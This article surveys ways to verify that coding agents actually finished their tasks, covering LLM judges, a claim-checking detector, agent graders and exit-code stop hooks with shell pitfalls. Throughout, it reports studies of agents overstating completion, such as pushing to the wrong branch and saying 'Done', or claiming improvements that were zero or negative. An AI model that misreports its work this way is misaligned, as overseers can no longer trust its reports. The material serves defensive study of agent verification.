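Advani also trained simple classifiers on labelled runs. On tau2-bench, a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. It takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge takes four seconds. When he trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell below 0.70, so a developer would need labelled examples from their own domain.

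He reports that if a person reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds only 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test data but nearly half of the judge's. When nearly half the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only a little over a fifth of them. The classifier still has a clear advantage in AUROC, which doesn't depend on these proportions, at 0.83 against 0.64.

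Several features of the study limit what users of coding agents can learn from it. Customer service involves policies and database entries rather than code and test output. The AppWorld agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations old. The AppWorld judges saw only the names of the calls, not the data they returned. The judges are also well behind current models.

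### Checking a report claim by claim

Yang and colleagues got much better results from a model that reads transcripts by asking it a narrower question. They used SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents in public software projects, and examined the agents' reports of what they had done. A claim in such a report is unfaithful if the session record contradicts it or does not fully establish it.

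The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 that qualified as work reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Unlike Tang and colleagues' collection of developers' complaints, this sample includes reports that nobody challenged. A single wrong number is enough to put an otherwise accurate report among the 162, so 37.24% is not the rate of false completion claims.

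Most unfaithful claims do concern completion, however. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents retracted or corrected after a developer objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's copy. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application and assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. In both cases the tests had passed, but they didn't establish what the agent claimed. Developers needed an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with such a problem.

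The team used these patterns to build FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record of the session up to that point, picks out the claims that can be checked, compares each with the record and returns a judgment with the supporting passages. For comparison, the team gave the same model the same material, which it could also search, and the one-line request "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. One researcher labelled the claims and another verified the labels.

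FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the one-line request. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims that get flagged). Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 for faithful claims, so a detector can't score well by handling only the more common kind. The 12.64-point improvement has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49.

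The published percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Method | Unfaithful claims missed, of 484 | Faithful claims wrongly flagged, of 1,872 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 63 (13%) | 42 (2.2%) |
| One-line request | 195 (40%) | 78 (4.2%) |

If an unflagged claim counts as accepted, the percentages are the false-acceptance rate a and the false-rejection rate r from the first section, applied to claims instead of tasks. The structured procedure cuts false acceptances by two thirds and false rejections by nearly half. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code fetched more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the one-line request didn't. FaithDetector can also be too strict. It flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards,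 even though that command normally creates it.

Yang and colleagues compared two complete procedures, so the result doesn't show which part of FaithDetector caused the gain. The one-line request didn't require the model to go through the claims one at a time, and that alone may account for much of the difference.

### Why the two results can both hold

Advani found judges that barely beat chance, while Yang and colleagues found one that catches 87% of unfaithful claims. These results can be compared using AUROC, which for a judge that only answers yes or no is the average of its accuracy on each of the two classes. FaithDetector scores 0.92 and the one-line request 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best judge on tau2-bench. Since even the one-line request did much better than Advani's judges, a better procedure can't explain the whole gap.

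Part of the difference probably comes from the models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, GPT-4o in 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The records they judged also differ. A coding session contains source files, changes and test output, and the model could search all of it. Advani's tau2-bench judges received customer-service conversations, and his AppWorld judges received only lists of calls.

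The biggest difference may be that Advani's judges had to decide whether the task was done, which requires knowing everything the task demanded, while FaithDetector checks whether the record supports a particular statement. In the `--since` example, an agent might truthfully report that the filtering works and the project's tests pass. The record supports both statements, so FaithDetector should flag neither, even though the task is unfinished. If the agent instead reports that it has met all three requirements, FaithDetector should flag the claim about invalid dates because the record doesn't support it. The method therefore works best on agents that claim too much, since it has nothing to check when an agent leaves a requirement out of its report.

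The two studies also used different sources for the correct answers. Advani checked the judges' verdicts against the final state of a database, which could reveal a fault that left no trace in the conversation. Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector's verdicts with those of people who had read the same record, and excluded claims that couldn't be settled from it. If an agent's code had a bug that no command exposed, the annotators would often have missed it too, and the detector's score would not have dropped.

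Neither study tested `/goal` or its default grader. The good result came from a flagship model following an elaborate procedure, whereas `/goal` by default asks a small model a single question about the whole condition. If the condition is precise, the grader only has to find a stated result in the transcript, which is closer to FaithDetector's task. A vague condition such as "the feature works" is closer to the question that Advani's judges couldn't answer. Users can choose a larger grader, but Anthropic warns that the setting also changes the model Claude Code uses for other background work, such as summarising conversations.

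### Bias towards a model's own work

One argument for a separate grader is that models may judge their own work too generously. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated identical actions as safer and more correct when the actions were framed as their own than when the framing was neutral. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code patch influenced by a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated and weaker for those of another model or a person.

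Keeping the action the same avoids a problem in many studies of self-preference, where a strong model may give its own answers higher marks simply because they are better. To address this problem, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality and counts only the excess as bias.

For code, a judge's verdicts can be checked against tests. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a "bias coefficient", which compares how many programs from a given source a judge accepts with how many pass their tests. A positive value means the judge accepts too many programs from that source. A judge can have a low bias and still be inaccurate, because false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. If 5 of 10 programs pass their tests and the judge accepts only the other 5, the coefficient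 is 0 even though every verdict is wrong.

These findings support giving the verdict to a fresh call, preferably to a different model, rather than asking the working model to judge what it has just written. By default, `/goal` does both unless the working model is Haiku. But self-preference is only one source of false acceptances. Advani's judges were mostly assessing other models' work and still failed, and even an impartial grader can't tell whether the work is finished if the transcript lacks the decisive test.

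### When the judge also directs the work

None of this shows whether a separate judge leads to more finished tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopArena*, come closest to measuring that. They used Qwen3.7-Plus as the working model throughout and varied who guided it through 80 large programming tasks. They ran each arrangement three times on every task, for 240 runs per arrangement, and used the benchmark's own checks to decide which runs succeeded.

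With "no control", the working model received the task once and worked until it stopped. With "fixed control", which imitates the `/goal` command in Codex, the harness restated the goal whenever the model stopped. That loop ended when the model wrote "Goal complete." as its last line, so the model still decided when it was finished.

In the remaining arrangements, another model acted as controller. After each stretch of work, a temporary copy of the working model summarized the task, the progress so far, the evidence and the open problems. The copy could read the files but couldn't run code. The controller received this summary and the original messages and tool outputs cited in it. It then assigned the next piece of work, asked for a specific check or stopped the run. Its instructions were to stop only when the evidence indicated that the whole task was complete.

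| Who guides the work | Full tasks completed | Estimated model cost per run | Working model's steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no control) | 27.50% | $2.61 | 136 |
| Fixed restatement of the goal | 31.25% | $9.47 | 211 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.17% | $11.97 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.33% | $32.66 | 331 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.75% | $11.58 | 224 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.75% | $20.63 | 324 |
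| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.17% | $12.69 | 243 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.25% | $34.68 | 356 |

Four of the six controllers did better than fixed restatement and two did worse. With the best controller, GPT-5.5, the agent completed 87 runs, compared with 75 with fixed restatement, but the estimated cost was more than three times as high, assuming providers give no discount for text they have already processed. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this difference of 5 percentage points would be about 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The lead also comes entirely from SlopCodeBench, one of the three sets of tasks, in which the agent has to extend its own code through several stages. There the agent completed 16 of 63 runs with GPT-5.5 and 3 with fixed restatement. On the other two sets combined, it completed one fewer run with GPT-5.5 than with fixed restatement.

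GLM 5.2 did poorly partly for a technical reason. In 271 of its 1,849 responses on full tasks, it reached the output limit, usually before producing any visible answer, and the benchmark counts an unusable response as a failed run. A harness that relies on a grader or controller has to handle missing verdicts, since one can ruin a run in which the working model was doing well.

A controller plans the work as well as judging it, so any gain can't be credited to its verdict alone. It can assign a neglected requirement or request a test that the working model wouldn't have run. The `/goal` grader has a weaker form of this influence through the reason it sends back. Controllers also tended to make the working model take more steps, which may account for some of the benefit. The success figures that Wang and colleagues report don't show how often a controller stopped too early or kept a finished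 task going.

The working model, Qwen3.7-Plus, also did well when it controlled another instance of itself, coming second among the six controllers at little more than a third of GPT-5.5's cost. This suggests that using a different model matters less than one might expect when the controller has a separate role, an organised summary and the power to ask for more evidence, although the comparison did not test for self-preference. The controller had no tools of its own, so it had to ask the working model to produce any further evidence.

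## A second model inspects and runs the work

A grader with its own tools can gather evidence that the working model never produced. If the transcript contains no test with an invalid date, this grader can run one, whereas the `/goal` grader can only point out that the test is missing.

Claude Code offers such a grader as an agent-based hook. When the working model tries to stop, the harness starts a subagent, a second agent with its own context that can read files, search the code and use other tools. Like the `/goal` grader, it returns a verdict with a reason. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the subagent gets 60 seconds by default and up to 50 rounds of tool use, while a prompt-based hook gets 30 seconds. A project whose tests run for several minutes needs a longer time limit, which the user can set. Anthropic labels agent-based hooks experimental and recommends hooks that run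 a command for production work.

### One check from start to finish

In the `--since` task, a good check could go like this:

1. The harness starts the grader with an empty context and gives it the user's original request and access to the workspace. It leaves out the working model's reasoning and closing message.
2. The grader turns the request into three things to check: the filtering, the error for an invalid date, and the unchanged existing reports.
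3. It reads the changed files and runs the project's tests, which pass.
4. It compares the tests with its list and finds none for invalid dates, so it runs the report with `--since 2026-02-30`. The program prints the complete report and exits with 0.
5. It returns "not finished", along with the command, the output and the requirement that the output violates.

The working model now has a fault it can reproduce. The empty context matters because, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* argues, the main agent's reasoning can't influence a reviewer that never sees it. But the verdict depends most on the fourth step, because a grader that stops once the project's tests pass will accept the work even though it had the tools to find the fault.

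Some developers therefore specify the order in which the grader checks the work. *WebGameBench* (2026), which tests agents on building browser games, has its grader open the game, try it briefly, and list what to check based on the specification. The grader must then test each item by playing before it relies on source code or logs, and must record what was on screen before and after each action. Each evaluation can take up to two hours.

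### An evaluator for long builds

*Harness design for long-running application development*, by an engineer at Anthropic, describes a harness with three agents. A planner expands a short prompt into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator tests it. The evaluator clicks through the running application using Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, and also checks the server and the database. It scores the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below the threshold, the work goes back to the generator.

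In the original version, the generator and evaluator also agreed on a "contract" before each stage. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator asked for changes until both agreed. The contract for one level editor contained 27 criteria. Negotiating the contract gives the evaluator a say in what counts as finished, but any misunderstanding the two agents share will end up in the contract.

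The engineer tried the harness on a program for making 2D games. The evaluator found that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. The code contained a function for filling the whole area, so someone skimming it could easily have concluded that the feature was there, but releasing the mouse button didn't trigger the function properly. A single agent with the same prompt produced a game whose characters didn't respond to input, while the harness produced one that the engineer could play. The harness cost over 20 times as much, and the engineer ran each setup only once. The comparison also can't separate the evaluator's contribution from the planner's, because the harness included both.

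At first, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed problems in unusual cases. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts he or she disagreed with, and revised the prompt. Even the improved version missed bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic concluded that a separate evaluator still tends to be generous, but is much easier to make critical than a model judging its own work. Anthropic based this conclusion on the engineer's experience and did not publish error rates.

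In a later build, a music production program, the evaluator caught features that looked present but didn't work. It reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. After a round of repairs, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music itself, because Claude can't hear.

### Rubrics that demand evidence

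Anthropic also sells this arrangement as a feature called outcomes, part of its hosted service Claude Managed Agents. The user writes a rubric listing the criteria for the finished product. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader judges each criterion separately in its own context window and sends its explanation back to the agent. The loop allows three iterations by default and 20 at most, and a run that reaches the limit is labeled differently from one that satisfied the grader.

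Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, warn that a grader approves everything unless the rubric requires it to find evidence. In their example, a model grades a research brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. If the rubric requires only that the brief cover demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph about them and pass it. If the rubric requires a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating costs, the grader has to find the number. For code, the equivalent evidence might be a file and line number. Nowicki and Bhat also advise describing what counts as proof rather than prescribing a command, because if the command is unavailable, the check may be skipped without anyone noticing. A list of things to ignore keeps the grader from sending work back over style.

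Their demonstration took three grading passes and just under 13 minutes. The grader rejected the second draft because it cited a company's press release, filed with the US securities regulator, where the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft, which gave a net loss for 2024, passed. But the rubric asked for the company's most recent report, and the 2025 annual report was already due by the time of the run in May 2026. The grader's explanation confirms the type of source but doesn't mention its date, so the grader seems to have overlooked the requirement that the report be the most recent.

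### Agreement with people and with tests

Research on such graders goes back to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which compared an agent, a plain model and three human experts as judges of AI-written software. It used DevAI, a set of 55 development tasks with 365 requirements. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review, puts the agent's agreement with human judgments at about 90%, compared with 60–70% for a plain model. The agent's evaluation cost $30.58 and took about two hours, compared with $1,297.50 and 86.5 hours for the human evaluation. Another survey, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), reports that the agent differed from the human majority only 0.3% of the time in one comparison. That is hard to reconcile with 90% agreement, unless the 0.3% is a difference between overall scores, in which errors in opposite directions cancel out.

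Newer studies of graders that operate web applications mostly find that they agree with people 80% to 90% of the time. The grader in *Vision2Web* (2026) matched human judgments on 218 of 250 test steps, or 87.2%. Agreement was 85.7% in *LiveEvalBench* (2026) and above roughly 80% in *WebUIProof* (2026). Some of the errors in WebUIProof occurred because graders ran out of steps or couldn't find a button, and agreement rose when the graders had more steps. A harness should treat these cases as missing verdicts rather than faults in the application.

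*EvoWeb* (2026) compared the grader with human judgments on 300 test runs. The two agreed 95.0% of the time in the 261 runs where the grader's screenshots were enough for a person to decide, but only 38.5% of the time in the 39 runs where a person had to inspect the application live. The sample is small, but it suggests that the grader is reliable only when its screenshots show the decisive behaviour.

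EvoWeb, like Vision2Web, gave the grader specific tests to carry out, so these figures measure whether it could perform a test and read the result. They don't measure whether it would have thought of the test itself, which an agent-based hook must also do when its prompt is "is the task finished?"

Verdicts on whole tasks are less accurate. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had agents judge records of long tasks on a computer. The best judge, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, the average of its accuracy on successful and on failed runs. If its errors were equally common in both groups and 35% of the work were finished, as in Multi-step SWE, about 70% of its acceptances would be right, compared with 43% for the coding agents' own claims. The comparison is rough because AgentHorizon's tasks mostly involve using software rather than writing it. Tools didn't help every judge.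 Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.6% when it judged directly and 70.4% when it used tools to search the record.

Other graders inspect code without relying on a live application. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) asked models whether an agent's patch was equivalent to a known correct one, and checked the answers by running tests. Models that answered in a single call were right 80–87% of the time. A version that explored the repository still made mistakes, such as guessing from a function's name what an outside library would do. *Dockerless* (2026) sends several subagents to search the repository for answers to questions such as where the fix should take effect. Both methods give the grader a correct patch for comparison, but no such patch exists when an agent works on a new task.

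Judging patches by reading alone may also become harder as coding agents improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models judge patches by 35 agents for 250 software issues, and compared their verdicts with test results. The judges saw only the issue and the patch. After adjusting for differences between tasks, they accepted patches that failed the tests 21–26 percentage points more often when the patches came from the stronger half of the agents than from the weaker half. This is probably because a strong agent's mistakes look more like correct code. Running the code can expose such a mistake if the grader chooses an input that triggers it.

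### Faults it can find and faults it shares

A grader that runs the work is most useful for checking the things users do that agents fail to test. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined every failed run in its experiments. In 75.3% of them, the agent had skipped a relevant check of the user's path through the program, or had tested a helper function or a stand-in instead. In one example, an internal merge routine passed the agent's own test while the live service continued to use the old behaviour. A grader that sent a request to the service could see the old behaviour, whereas one that only read the transcript would see a passing test. The 75.3% figure doesn't measure how often a real grader would think to run such a check.

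A grader with access to the workspace can still misread the request. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a second agent's tests are less likely to repeat the first agent's mistake only if the second agent doesn't adopt the same interpretation. It may pick up that interpretation by reading the first agent's code, explanation or tests. In the `--since` task, the working model may have written a test named "invalid date falls back to full report". A grader that reads this test before thinking about the request may take the fallback for intended behaviour. It can reduce that risk by deriving its checks from the request before reading the test.

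Two models can also independently misread a task in the same way. If the report's rows carry timestamps, both may assume that a date starts at midnight in UTC, the international reference time, when the user meant local time. The working model's mistake will then pass the grader's tests. Instances of the same model share their training data, so *Who Verifies the Builder?* treats it as an open empirical question whether a separate context is enough to prevent such shared mistakes or the grader should be a different model.

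Graders that write their own tests can make the opposite error and reject valid work. *VerifierBench* (2026), which asks models to write programs that check solutions to a task, examines 16 such programs that imposed conditions the task didn't justify. The models had tested their checkers, but in eight cases only with solutions that met the unjustified condition. One checker for the web framework Django restricted where a fix could be made, and the model that wrote it tested it with a fix in a permitted place. Another mishandled an optional argument when the caller left it out, but every correct solution in its tests supplied that argument. The researchers call this "confirmatory self-testing". Coding agents' own tests have the same weakness, but in a grader it leads to false rejections.

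### Cost and repeatability

Anthropic's music program cost $124.70 and took nearly four hours to produce. The three rounds of evaluation accounted for $10.39 and 25 minutes of that. The grader's findings led to two further rounds of building, which cost another $42.77 and took 73 minutes. Together, evaluation and repairs made up 43% of the cost.

The evaluator's value also depends on the model it checks. When Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the generator could handle more tasks reliably by itself, and the evaluator became unnecessary overhead for those tasks. It still helped with work near the limit of the model's ability. In the formula from the first section, a high p leaves few unfinished tasks for the evaluator to catch.

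A model can give different verdicts on the same work, even when the evidence is fixed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 records eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) found less consistency when GPT-6 Luna voted three times on whether a requirement was satisfied, unmet or unresolved. The votes split in 9 of 36 decisions about work by GLM-5.3 and in 6 of 73 about work by GPT-6.1 Sol. The two agents left different evidence and reached different requirements, so the gap may come from harder cases rather than bias in the judge.

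Small inconsistencies can add up over a whole task. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of the same judge disagreed on only 3.29% of 941 decisions, but the strict score for how well the agent had followed its instructions was 26% in one run and 20% in the other. Human judges also arrived at 20%.

A grader that operates the program adds another source of variation, because it may try different actions each time. In LiveEvalBench, scores for the same request had an average standard deviation of 23.8 points with a single evaluation pass and 17.6 with repeated evaluation. Narrow questions appear to help. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested an agent that grades financial spreadsheets. Each of the 218 test examples was built to satisfy or violate one criterion, and the agent judged 207 correctly in all three attempts. Over all attempts, it missed 11 of 327 violations and wrongly rejected 1 of 327 clean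 examples. However, the violations were unambiguous, and the grader was given the criterion to check. A grader of the `--since` task has to identify invalid dates as a case to test, and may do so on one run but not the next.

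## A command's exit code decides

If a test suite includes a test with an invalid date, that test runs every time the suite runs, and the harness receives the result as an exit code that needs no interpretation. A command can therefore end the loop without any model's judgment, as long as the harness runs the command itself and acts on the right exit code.

### From a process to a verdict

A program ends with an exit code, a small whole number that the operating system passes to whatever started the program, such as a shell or a harness. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page in the manual for the Bash shell, explains that only 0 means success so that the other numbers can distinguish ways to fail. Bash returns 127 if it can't find a command and 126 if it finds the command but can't execute it. If a signal kills the command, Bash returns 128 plus the signal's number, so a test run that the system kills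 with signal 9 for using too much memory returns 137.

A harness can build a loop on this number:

```
prompt = user_request
repeat at most max_turns times:
    run_agent(prompt)              # ends when the model stops calling tools
    status, output = run(check_command)
    if status == 0:
        return DONE
    prompt = "The check failed:" + last_lines(output)
return HALT                        # turn limit reached
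```

The model can't end this loop by claiming success, because its closing message doesn't affect the decision. After a failure, the model receives the names of the failing tests or the compiler's errors at the start of its next turn. The turn limit is necessary because some checks can never pass.

Unix shells have a similar loop built in: `until make test; do agent "Fix the failing tests"; done`. In POSIX, the standard for Unix shells, `until` repeats its body as long as the command returns a nonzero exit code (The Open Group, 2024). This version has no turn limit and doesn't pass the test output to the agent. It also runs the tests first, so the agent never starts if they already pass.

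A check that passes before the work begins can't show that the work was done. For bug fixes, Anthropic advises writing a test that reproduces the bug, confirming that it fails for the expected reason, and only then asking for the fix.

### Who runs the command

A `/goal` condition, a file of standing instructions or a stop hook can each require that `npm test` exits 0, but only the stop hook makes the harness run the command. Under `/goal`, the working model runs it and the grader reads about the result. Anthropic also suggests instructing Claude to run the build, the tests and the linter before it reports a task complete, and to paste the output. That output comes from real tools, but the model chooses whether to run them, with which options, and how much to paste. The same guidance recommends a hook for organisations that want a guarantee.

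A harness can also start a check automatically and still leave the verdict to a model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a system that checks after every turn whether the promised output files exist and contain data. A model inspects the files, and its judgment is only advisory. Jarmak notes that a binding refusal would need a command hook. Jarmak recommends that the agent control the code, a separate controller run the check, and a third component release the work, so that the agent can't record its own success or leave out a failed check.

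An experiment by Park and Choi, cited by Jarmak, illustrates what happens without that separation. They kept the agent and its tools the same and varied what information the judge received. Over 54 cycles, the agent claimed an improvement every time, but 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's own verdict accepted all 54, worsening the best result reached so far by 19%. On a task where success could be verified from the work itself, the judge made no errors. The experiment used a single testbed. It supports giving the judge access to the work, but not using commands in particular, since a judge with tools has that access too.

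### What the exit code offers

A command's exit code doesn't depend on how the agent describes its work. Some of Advani's judges changed their verdict when only the closing message changed, whereas a test run would have returned the same exit code. Rerunning a command on unchanged code in the same environment usually gives the same result. A run uses machine time but no model tokens, and anyone with the repository and its dependencies can repeat it.

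Commands reliably catch several common faults if they cover the affected code:

- `npm run build` fails if the code doesn't build.
- `tsc --noEmit` fails if a TypeScript project contains type errors.
- `npm test` fails if a change breaks behaviour that the tests cover.
- `test -s dist/report.js` fails if that file is missing or empty.

Joining these with `&&` produces one command that returns 0 only if all four succeed. Anthropic recommends wrapping a project's checks in a single command like this so the agent doesn't have to know the sequence.

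The condition about coverage matters because the automated checks in VentureBeat's migration story evidently didn't build everything, and the existing tests in the `--since` task would return 0 even if the code still ignored invalid dates.

### Failures that the shell turns into 0

An exit code can also be wrong about the checks that did run. A check command is often a line of shell code, and the shell computes the code for the whole line from its parts. Under the rules in The Open Group's standard, each of these lines can return 0 after a test has failed:

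- `npm test | tail -20` returns the status of `tail`, which succeeds at printing the last 20 lines.
- `npm test || true` runs `true` after a failure and returns its status. People add this to keep a script going and may forget to remove it.
- `npm test; echo "Checks finished"` returns the status of `echo`.
- `for d in api web; do (cd $d && npm test); done` returns the status of the last test run, so a failure in `api` disappears if `web` passes.
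- `npm test &` starts the tests in the background and returns 0 immediately.

The shell option pipefail fixes the first line by making a pipeline return a failure if any command in it fails. Austin Group's *Add set -o pipefail*, the proposal to include the option in POSIX, argues that in most script pipelines every command is expected to succeed. The Korn shell has had the option since 1998, but dash and the standard shells of FreeBSD and NetBSD lacked it at the time of the proposal. The 2024 edition of POSIX includes it.

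These differences can affect a stop hook because Claude Code runs one-line hooks with `sh` on macOS and Linux, and `sh` is not the same shell on every system. Putting the hook in a script whose first line names Bash avoids this uncertainty.

#### No tests, or only skipped tests

A test runner can finish normally without having tested anything. The Python command `pytest -k since` selects the tests with "since" in their names. If there are none, it returns 5, which a harness will correctly treat as a failure. The JavaScript runner Jest also returns a failure when it finds no tests, unless it is run with `--passWithNoTests`. But `go test ./...` prints "no test files" for a Go package without tests and returns 0.

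Skipped tests are harder to notice. If every selected test skips itself because no database is running, pytest returns 0. Pytest prints how many tests it skipped, but a harness that reads only the exit code will accept the work.

### Right answers about the wrong code

A passing result may also describe something other than the agent's finished work.

A hook can run its tests in the wrong directory. Claude Code runs hooks in the current directory, which changes as the model moves around the project. After `cd packages/api`, a hook that runs `npm test` tests only that package. Starting the hook with `cd "$CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR"` fixes this but can cause another problem. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, this variable still points to the original copy of the repository after the agent moves into a git worktree, which is a second working copy. The hook then tests code that the agent hasn't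 changed, and the tests will probably pass. The `cwd` field in the input that Claude Code sends to each hook gives the directory Claude is working in.

**A check can run before the last edit.** The agent runs `npm test`, gets a pass, and then deletes an import it thinks is unused. The pass applies only to the code before that deletion. This mostly affects checks that the agent runs, because the harness in the loop above waits until the turn is over. But a turn can end while a background agent is still editing files. `/goal` postpones its verdict in that case, but whoever writes a stop hook has to handle it. Claude Code gives the hook a list of the background tasks still running, which the script can check before accepting a result.

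`go test ./...` may print "(cached)" and repeat an earlier pass instead of running the tests. Go reruns them if the source code changes, but it doesn't detect changes to a remote service. The option `-count=1` forces a fresh run.

### Flaky tests and timeouts

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it expects a server to start within one second. If each of 50 tests independently fails 1% of the time on correct code, that code passes the whole suite in only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of runs. The false-rejection rate r from the first section is then 39%.

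Jarmak cites a study by Ge and Zhang of the build histories of 1,960 open-source Java projects on GitHub. Developers reran 3.2% of builds without changing the code, and 67.73% of those gave a different result, so about 2.2% of all builds were demonstrably flaky. The true share could be higher, since nobody reran the rest. The 67.73% doesn't apply to builds in general, because developers rerun the ones they already suspect.

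Timeouts can lead to either kind of error, depending on the harness. The Linux command `timeout 600 npm test` stops the tests if they run longer than ten minutes and returns 124. The simple loop above treats this as a failed check and prompts the agent to fix its code, even if the machine was just slow. But if a Claude Code stop hook reaches its own time limit, the agent is free to stop.

Jarmak recommends recording such events separately from failed tests. An infrastructure error should block release and may justify another attempt, but it shouldn't count against the code. The exit code alone is often not enough to tell the two apart. An exit code of 127 may mean that nobody installed the test runner on this machine, or that the agent broke the script that calls it. Running the same check on the code as it was before the agent's changes helps show which happened.

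### Which codes stop an agent from stopping

Claude Code doesn't treat every nonzero code from a stop hook as a failed check. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, the outcomes are as follows:

| What the hook does | What happens to the agent |
|---|---|
| Exits 0 without a JSON decision | It stops |
| Exits 0 and prints a JSON decision to block, with a reason | It continues and receives the reason |
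| Exits 2 | It continues and receives the hook's error output |
| Exits 1, or any code except 0 and 2, without valid JSON | It stops |
| Exits 2 with no standard output and an error about a missing file | It stops |
| Fails to start, or reaches its time limit (600 seconds by default) | It stops |

The case in the fourth row is easy to miss. `npm test` normally returns 1 when a test fails, so a developer who installs it directly as a stop hook gets a check that runs after every turn and never blocks anything. `make test` happens to work because GNU make returns 2 on errors. Anthropic's reference warns that 1 doesn't block, even though it is the conventional failure code, and says to use 2 to enforce a policy.

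For hooks on some other events, the setting `onFailure: "block"` turns a crash or timeout into a refusal. It has no effect on stop hooks, because a refusal would send Claude back to work, and Anthropic reasons that Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. This avoids a pointless loop, but it also means that a mistyped path in the settings disables the check.

The exception for missing files can hide a real fault. If a hook checks for dist/report.js and its only output is the error "dist/report.js: No such file or directory", followed by exit code 2, Claude Code treats the hook as broken. It then lets the agent stop, even though the check correctly found that the file was missing. This doesn't happen if the hook also prints any ordinary text to standard output.

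Anthropic's reference includes an example that converts a failing `npm test` into exit code 2, for the moment when an agent marks a task as completed. It sends the model a sentence saying that the tests aren't passing, but not the test results. The following version for a stop hook on Linux returns the results as well:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
echo "Running the stop check"
if ! output=$(timeout 540 npm test 2>&1); then
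  echo "$output" | tail -n 100 >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

The first `echo` avoids the exception for missing files. The 540-second limit expires before Claude Code's own, so a test run that hangs leads to a refusal. The pipeline with `tail` is harmless because the script has already recorded the failure and sets its own exit code on the next line.

Even with a correct hook, the agent can stop without passing the check. If a hook has sent the agent back eight times in a row without a tool call in between, Claude Code overrides the next refusal and ends the turn. Stop hooks also don't run if the user interrupts the agent or an API error ends the turn. A program that uses the agent's work should therefore run the check again after the session.

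### Tying the result to a revision

A pass is useful later only if someone can tell which code passed. Git gives each commit a hash, an identifier computed from its contents and history, and a harness can run the check on exactly that commit in a fresh directory:

```bash
set -e
rev=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
dir=$(mktemp -d)
git worktree add --detach "$dir" "$rev"
cd "$dir"
npm ci
npm test
```

The first line makes the script stop at the first command that fails. `git worktree` then creates a clean copy of the commit, and `npm ci` installs the exact dependency versions the project recorded.

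Running the tests in a clean checkout can reveal faults that don't show up in the agent's own directory. Suppose the agent working on `--since` puts its filtering code in a new file but never adds the file to git. The tests pass in its directory, where the file exists, but fail in the clean copy, as they would for every other developer. A fresh directory also prevents leftovers from earlier attempts, such as generated files or installed packages, from affecting the result. Jarmak also recommends blocking network access during the check unless the task needs it, because code that depends on a changing remote service may pass one day and fail the next.

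Checking the number of passing tests is a second safeguard. Suppose the project had 210 passing tests before the agent began. If a run afterwards returns 0 with only 190 passes, some tests have disappeared or no longer run, and the harness should refuse the result. To check this, the harness needs a machine-readable report, which most test runners can produce. Jarmak proposes writing these expectations down before the work starts. The example contract specifies the command, an exit status of 0, a non-empty test report, a non-empty package, and a time limit of 12 minutes.

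For the `--since` task, the record of a check might look like this:

```
revision:     3f9c2e1, based on main at a70b114
command:      npm ci && npm test
exit code:    0
tests:        213 passed, 0 failed, 2 skipped (at least 210 passes required)
environment:  Node 22, network off
verdict:      accepted
```

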